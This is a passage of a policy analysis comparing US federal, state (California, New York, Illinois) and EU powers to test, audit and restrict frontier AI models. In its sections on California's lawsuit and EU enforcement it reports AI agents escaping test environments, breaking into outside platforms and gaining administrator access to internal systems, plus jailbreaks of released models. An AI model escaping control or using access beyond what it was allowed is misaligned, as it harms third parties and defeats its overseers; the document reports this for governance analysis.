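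Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity therefore works somewhat like a disclosure duty, although it covers only one company. The detailed terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether withholding a model from testing would break the commitments, or how serious an attack must be before Anthropic has to report it.

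### The gated release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced a limited launch of its next generation of models. It had shown the government the models' capabilities and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. Spencer Fane identifies the model as GPT-5.6 and says only approved customers could use it. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that it lasted two weeks.

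OpenAI agreed to a delay two weeks after Lutnick's order to Anthropic, though no one publicly cited a law that required one. Perhaps it would have agreed without that order. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, and a staged launch can be good security practice. But Altman had reservations about the arrangement. "Extensive safety testing is not a bad idea," he wrote in a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

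De Mooy shares that concern. In August she said roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and she found no published criteria for choosing them. A hospital or small security firm that wanted access would not have known how to apply or why it had been left out.

### What the Defense Production Act can reach

Unlike export controls, the Defense Production Act can apply even when no foreigner has access to a model, which is one reason President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order required companies training very large models to tell the government about their training runs, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure California later used in SB 53, but it was much lower for models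 trained mainly on biological sequence data.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would have notified BIS of any training run above the threshold, or any very large computing cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, including about test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A developer would have reported a model before training it, while the duties in SB 53 mostly begin with a release or an incident. BIS never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order behind it on January 20, 2025.

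Biden's lawyers based the reporting duty on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can meet the needs of national defence. Wilful refusal to comply is a crime. Critics, many of them Republicans, thought that even a reporting duty used a law about military supply to regulate AI in general. Supporters could respond that the military was using AI models more and had an interest in knowing whether they were reliable and whether a rival could steal them.

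It is harder to argue that the act allows compulsory testing. Section 705 mentions inspecting a company's "premises or property", and a model is arguably property. The act also lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, so the government might order access to a model as it would order steel. De Mooy assumes that the act could force developers to hand over their models. However, inspections under section 705 have to serve the purposes of the act, and protecting the public from a commercial chatbot may not be one of them. Commerce's rules for priority orders also let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. Testers would often want a version of the model without safeguards, and a developer could say it has never sold that version.

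Executive Order 14110 avoided most of the dispute over compelled testing because it required companies to report test results but not to run tests. A developer that had done little testing would have had little to report. A future president could revive the reporting duty without new legislation as long as the Defense Production Act remained in force, though Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically. Using the act to compel a test would probably lead to a lawsuit before any test took place.

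### The government as a customer

As a buyer, the federal government can ask for almost anything as a condition of a contract. On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the administration to screen frontier models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities before release and to deny federal contracts to companies that failed, CNA reported. The proposal would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements.

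Contract terms could cover everything that is hard to get under the other powers, such as a model without safeguards, repeat tests after an update and prompt notice of an incident. Because the developer agrees to these terms, there is less to litigate. The weakness is that a developer can decide it doesn't need the contract. If it failed the review, it would lose federal business but could still sell the model to everyone else. A company that earns most of its revenue from private customers may accept that loss.

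The Pentagon has a harsher option, the supply-chain risk designation, which it used against Anthropic in early 2026. The designation can stop other contractors from using a company's products in their military work, so the company can lose more than its direct sales to the government. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, including its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act before he chose the designation.

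Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked it in March with a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation under another statute. The company was still pursuing its lawsuit in July, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Rozenshtein, who finds the legal basis of the export letter at least plausible, calls the supply-chain designation "legally dubious". The designation had nothing to do with a failed test, and it is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to use federal contracts to promote safety, because the same threat could make a developer drop a safeguard.

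### What investigators can demand

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. If it does suspect an unfair or deceptive practice, it can demand documents, written answers, testimony and "tangible things". These powers clearly cover existing test results and incident records. It is less clear that they cover access to a running model, and if a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

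The commission gains more power once it has a case. In a 2019 settlement, it made Facebook accept 20 years of independent privacy assessments. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete algorithms built with users' pictures, and in 2023 it secured an order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. An AI developer that lied about its safeguards could plausibly face an order to hire an outside auditor or withdraw a product. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks, which would help the FTC because it could compare the promises in them with what the company did. But all of this happens after the harm or the lie, and it usually takes years.

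In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI the same month over the Hugging Face breach. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the president's AI task force, so he is investigating some of the companies whose voluntary commitments the task force is meant to coordinate.

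Congress is likely to ask AI companies more questions in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee can subpoena executives and documents and publish what it learns, but it cannot order a test or delay a release. If a witness defies a subpoena, criminal prosecution depends on the Justice Department, and several new models may be released before a civil suit ends.

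All these investigations begin when the government asks for information. A developer does not have to report an incident unasked just because it would interest an investigator, so a subpoena is a poor substitute for a duty to report.

### Speed, discretion and the missing appeal

The government can impose export controls faster than Congress can legislate. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* states the government's case well: if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the conservative choice is to stop access first and "adjudicate the technical merits later". A suspension can be reversed, unlike the theft of an exploit.

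But no one adjudicated anything later. Commerce and Anthropic negotiated in private, and Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not provide for a hearing or an appeal. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agency action. A developer whose only complaint is that Commerce misread the evidence therefore has little basis for a lawsuit, and must argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It may also not want to sue an agency that can cut off its foreign customers, and the plaintiff in June was a customer rather than Anthropic.

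A mistaken halt also harms security. Organisations were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software, and Axios reported that its removal weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new frontier releases. That sounds exaggerated, but the company had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Anthropic is right that officials need some way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

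Supporters of discretion can say that no statute written in advance would have handled the events of June as well. Commerce restored selected defenders' access to Mythos 5 while it continued to examine Fable 5, and dropped the controls once it was satisfied. But the same discretion allows officials to treat similar models differently. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting. This does not establish that the order was retaliation, but without a published standard, Commerce cannot easily show that it wasn't.

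Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for that standard on June 18. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions, including whether Commerce had tested all models the same way, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could return. Kessler was less encouraging in July. When asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

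Export control has long combined secret assessments with public limits, even if he is right about regulation in general. De Mooy gives the example of encryption, where the government published the key lengths that brought a product under control but kept its own methods classified. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for AI by describing the models of concern in an existing temporary category for newly controlled items. De Mooy would add a time limit for each review, release by default when it expires, written reasons and an appeal to another authority. Commerce could adopt much of this without a new law.

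Anthropic wants Congress to go further. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how Lutnick had done it.

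## The case for mandatory disclosure checked by auditors: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. These laws are milder than the statute Anthropic asked Congress for, which would let the government block an unsafe release. Under the state laws, each developer still decides how dangerous a model must be before withholding it.

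Supporters of these laws argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write stricter ones. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. A disclosure law offers a way out because legislators can pass it now and use what the companies reveal to decide what to do next. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. For example, UK AISI's estimate of how fast AI cyber capability grows went out of date within months. A legislature that takes most of a year to pass a bill would struggle to keep a list of required tests current.

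### What California kept and dropped from SB 1047

California first tried a stricter law. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would not have needed state approval to release a model, but they could have been sued if they misjudged the risk. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

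The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom himself said the bill might give the public a false sense of security because it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

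Newsom then convened a group of academics to propose an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), published that June, proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and the government would have ways to check their claims. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to carry out the recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the result as much narrower than SB 1047.

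SB 53 kept SB 1047's written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but dropped its ban on dangerous releases, shutdown requirement and annual audit. A developer could have broken the law under SB 1047 by releasing a model that was too dangerous, but under SB 53, releasing the same model breaks the law only if the developer fails to disclose what the act requires, makes false statements about the risk, or departs from its own plan. Dropping the audit did the most to weaken the "verify" half of "trust but verify." Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor.

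### How SB 53 works

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what they do in response, how they protect the model's weights, and who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the framework. The framework must also address risks from the developer's own use of its models. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

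The release report gives the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

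The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that the public doesn't see. When lawyers began advising companies on the act, the office had no official reporting system, only contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The guide advises companies to decide for themselves what "discovering" an incident means, because the act's deadlines start at discovery but the act doesn't define the word.

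Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, but employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own lawsuits, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Once an employee shows that the company probably retaliated, the company has to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. A court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and update anyone who raises a concern on the investigation.

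The whistleblower rules matter more in SB 53 than they would in a law with auditors. A published framework is only useful to the Attorney General if he can find out whether the company followed it, and SB 53 doesn't require outside auditors to check. The staff who assess the risks are best placed to notice a broken commitment, but they could lose their careers, and usually shares, by reporting it.

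### New York's RAISE Act

New York started with a bill closer to SB 1047. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks and required companies to report safety incidents to the public (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

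Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended act has no ban on dangerous releases. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York cannot enforce it yet. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements.

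New York did add a dedicated office that California lacks, within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must file current information with the state about their business and owners. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the act also provides for rulemaking, so New York can refine its requirements without a new statute. This partly answers the worry that an AI law will soon be out of date, but it also makes the law harder to judge before the first rules appear.

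### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, after the Illinois House passed it unanimously. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that California's SB 53 was one of its models, but Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had removed. From 2028, a large developer must have an independent third party audit it every year. Illinois therefore has a version of the third of the five powers described at the start, the power to make a developer bring in an outside examiner.

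How much auditing adds will depend on what the auditor has to examine. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Auditors can also assess adequacy, meaning whether the promises would control the risk, which is harder and more useful. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require auditors to do both. Neither kind of audit necessarily includes a new test of the model, since an auditor might only read the developer's records and interview its staff.

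SB 315 also has no system for licensing the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Developers will choose and presumably pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, but no regulator will be able to bar a bad auditor from the work. Earlier versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess a developer's risk controls, but the version the state enacted in 2026 only directs a legislative commission to study the idea.

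California took up the same problem in September 2026 with two measures dating from 2025, SB 813 on verifiers and AB 1405 on auditors. SB 813 originally would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in injury lawsuits. The original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Neither early version would have made a developer submit to a test, because certification was voluntary and enrolment bound only the auditors. AB 1405 would have been more useful alongside a duty like the one in Illinois, which requires audits but does not oversee the auditors.

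The three state laws now compare as follows.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026; audits from 2028 |
| What the public receives | Safety frameworks and release reports | Safety frameworks and release reports | Safety frameworks and release reports |
| What the government receives | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Incident reports and ownership filings | Incident reports and ownership filings |
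| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million, for repeat violations | $3 million, for repeat violations |

No official in any of the three states appears to have the power to order a test. California's SB 53 grants none, and the Future of Privacy Forum's fairly detailed comparison of the duties in all three laws mentions no such power in New York or Illinois. New York's rulemaking might come closest, but a rule requiring developers to hand over models for government testing would go well beyond the duties in that comparison, and a developer would probably challenge it. The state's Attorney General probably enforces the law in Illinois, as in California and New York.

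### Why supporters expect disclosure to work

The text of these laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier, endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and wrote that the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states.

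OpenAI's support may show that the laws are practical, or that they require little. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and its benefit is "leveling the playing field". This matters because, without a law, a careful developer bears costs that a careless competitor avoids, and can drop its commitments whenever the competition gets too close. SB 53 requires both to publish frameworks, which readers can compare.

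Common requirements could also give legislators better evidence. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating" transparency. If several developers report that their safeguards fail in the same way, a legislature can write a rule about that failure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

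However, disclosure produces evidence only if somebody checks what is disclosed. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, say California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also call SB 53 a first step that "will not, and should not" be the last. Their assessment is well informed but not entirely detached. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

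Dean Ball, who advised on the same Carnegie study and has since joined OpenAI, makes a different criticism in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). He argues that legislators use the word "transparency" because it sounds gentler than "regulation", and that they now apply it to so many kinds of bill that it is no longer useful. The criticism partly applies to these three laws, because a duty to follow a published framework, or to pay for an annual audit, regulates what a company does and not only what it discloses.

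### When the developer writes the standard

The main objection to SB 53 is that each developer writes the standard that the state holds it to. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could comply with a very high danger threshold and weak safeguards, as long as it described those safeguards honestly and followed its plan exactly. It might even face less legal risk than a competitor that promised more and fell short. Companies' lawyers would then have a reason to replace firm commitments in the framework with phrases such as "where appropriate".

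Supporters reply that the law makes broken promises punishable. Before 2026, a developer that abandoned its own safety policy might have faced bad publicity or perhaps a consumer-protection claim. Now California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its promise. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and explain it. Developers also wrote most of their commitments before the law existed, when they were trying to impress customers, employees and governments, and would be embarrassed to withdraw them all.

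A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish that a developer violated its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for cyberattacks. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model in case the model itself misbehaved. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant in a document that it could edit to remove the ambiguity.

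An auditor could help with a dispute like this by recording what the framework meant before a release depended on it. But an auditor allowed only to check compliance would have to accept a clear but weak framework. Legislators could address this by setting minimum standards or letting auditors judge adequacy. Either change would bring back some of the problem disclosure was supposed to avoid, because someone outside the company would have to decide how safe is safe enough.

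### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control, while breaking its internal policies and missing signs that agents had been escaping for weeks. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

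These are the kind of broken promises that supporters of SB 53 want to make punishable. But the caption of the complaint cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and not SB 53. Bonta may have had practical reasons for leaving it out. SB 53 does not require developers to test their models safely, and its definition of an incident fits poorly when nobody is hurt. Its penalty clause also provides only for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

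He gave up a much larger fine per violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and mentions more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation by both entities, the total would be about $400,000. Courts can count in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled. The court-ordered changes would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than a fine of about $400,000.

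OpenAI gave the figure of 80 to the Attorney General's office. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But according to the complaint, they include serious episodes, such as one in which agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI may have reported some of these to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law's reporting duty worked.

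Bonta has also had trouble getting the details from OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state with the country's oldest frontier AI law still had to rely mainly on what the developer chose to hand over. An annual audit would probably not have caught an attack that lasted two and a half days, but it might well have found the gaps in monitoring that let agents escape unnoticed in the weeks before.

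OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

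In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. These changes would regulate how developers build models, which SB 53 mostly avoids, but would still leave the monitoring to the developers.

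Bonta's lawsuit may yet get him more than SB 53 could. If a judge found that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, the judge could perhaps order the company to let outsiders examine its safeguards. But by the time Bonta wins, if he does, OpenAI may have replaced the models involved several times.

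## The case for a regulator with a right of access: the European Union, China and South Korea

California's Attorney General says he got little from OpenAI with his subpoenas, but a regulator with a right of access can demand the model itself. The European Union has been able to enforce such a right since August 2, 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that refuse access. China requires official clearance before a chatbot opens to the public, although its tests mostly concern the content of the answers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January, makes developers of the largest models report on the models' risks but gives officials much weaker tools.

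Supporters of standing powers argue that somebody should check a developer's description of its own model, and that officials should be able to check it without waiting for an accident. The European Union is the best test of that argument because its AI Act sets out each power and the conditions for using it.

### What the developer owes before anyone asks

The AI Act places the first duty to test on the provider. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is this powerful if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware from attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

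This goes further than SB 53, because the Commission can penalise a provider whose tests were too weak, whatever it had promised.

Article 55 does not say that outsiders must run the tests. The Act's preamble refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which seems to let a provider justify running the tests itself. However, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

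The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the firmer commitment. A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security promises to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for systemic risks. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is generous because there are few evaluators in the field. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and test results around the time of release.

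Signatories also promise to run lighter tests during development, at points they set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute. Once the model is on the market, they promise to give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Article 55 still applies to Meta. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties, and the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

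### From an alert to a fine

Suppose biologists suspect that a model on sale in Europe can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. They might take their evidence to the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the alert needs a simple majority and must set out the facts and reasons behind it.

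The Commission may act on an alert but does not have to, and it can also act without one. Its usual first step is a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. In this case the Commission would probably ask for the developer's biology tests and an explanation of how they were run. Before sending the request, the AI Office may hold talks with the company, called a "structured dialogue", which could settle the matter early.

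If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and give reasons when it requests access. The Commission's July regulation lets the Office specify how fast the connection to the model must be, so that a provider cannot grant access that is too slow for the tests to run.

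The Commission may want outside virologists to do this work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. An expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information can lose the appointment.

If the virologists confirm the danger, *Article 93* lets the Commission request mitigation measures where its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These requests are effectively binding because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

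Oddly, the article lets the Commission require mitigation only after an evaluation, but withdrawal, a far more severe step, need only be "necessary and appropriate". If the Commission ordered a model off the market without testing it, the developer would surely argue in court that the order was disproportionate. Most cases would probably end sooner, because the developer can offer a fix, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case.

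A bad test result does not by itself justify a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must find that the provider, deliberately or through negligence, broke the Act's rules, withheld information or gave false answers, refused access to the model, or ignored a requested measure. If the developer in this example had tested competently, reported honestly and repaired the model when asked, it would not be fined. Otherwise the fine could reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

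Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file under a confidentiality agreement. The company can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. These rules give the company much more protection than Anthropic had against the export order in June.

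The process could also be slow. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each new request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission has no deadline for finishing an evaluation. In an emergency, it would have to rely on its power to impose interim measures.

### What the Commission has done since August

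Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year, so access depended on what each company offered. OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model while talks with Anthropic had not yet reached the question of access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

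The Commission first used its new powers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to the law-firm commentary in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set of requests, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they secured those models, used outside evaluators and monitored use after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

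The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a reader of the Act into thinking they were optional. A company can leave a simple request unanswered when it concerns certain AI systems, the finished products built on models, but providers of general-purpose models must answer. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said the binding requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

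By November all the companies had replied, but Virkkunen was not satisfied with what she knew about the summer's escapes. On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

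*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Brussels has admitted OpenAI did not file the report the Act required about an incident in May, when the company's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for sharing software. That seems a promising case for a fine, since the Commission would have to prove only that a report was missing, not judge the quality of OpenAI's safety work.

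Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in December, cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities for testing advanced models. But four months after its powers took effect, the Commission has publicly confirmed using only the mildest of them, the power to ask questions, against the two companies.

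### Whether these powers reach a model inside the company

The AI Act mainly regulates products on the market, but the agents that broke out this summer were being tested. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The preamble adds that a provider's duties should not apply to its own model when it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

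A developer whose staff were already using an unannounced model, as Anthropic's were with Mythos Preview, could therefore argue that the Commission had no right to demand access to it yet. The argument would be weaker if the staff used the model to write or run the company's commercial software, because that use might be essential to a service the company sells, though the Act does not specify how essential it must be.

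The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", which in its view begins with the main training run and ends when the developer retires the model. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it mentions risks that stem from a model's development. But under the Act, a developer becomes a provider by putting a model on the market. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can plausibly ask how the developer handled it during training. It is harder to see how the same duties bind a company that may never release its model.

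In practice, the Commission does not claim to enforce the Act throughout a model's lifecycle. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed official told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official said the Act does become enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack on it affected customers in the EU. Commission officials compare the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

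Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service when it escaped from a test. He seems right about the wording, because putting a product into service is normally a company's decision. The comparison with a virus explains why a regulator should have authority over escapes, but it doesn't show that legislators granted that authority in 2024.

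Bloomberg's sources mention a different legal theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be much easier to defend if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) stops covering testing once a model reaches the market. For an unreleased model, the Commission would still have to win the argument about the lifecycle.

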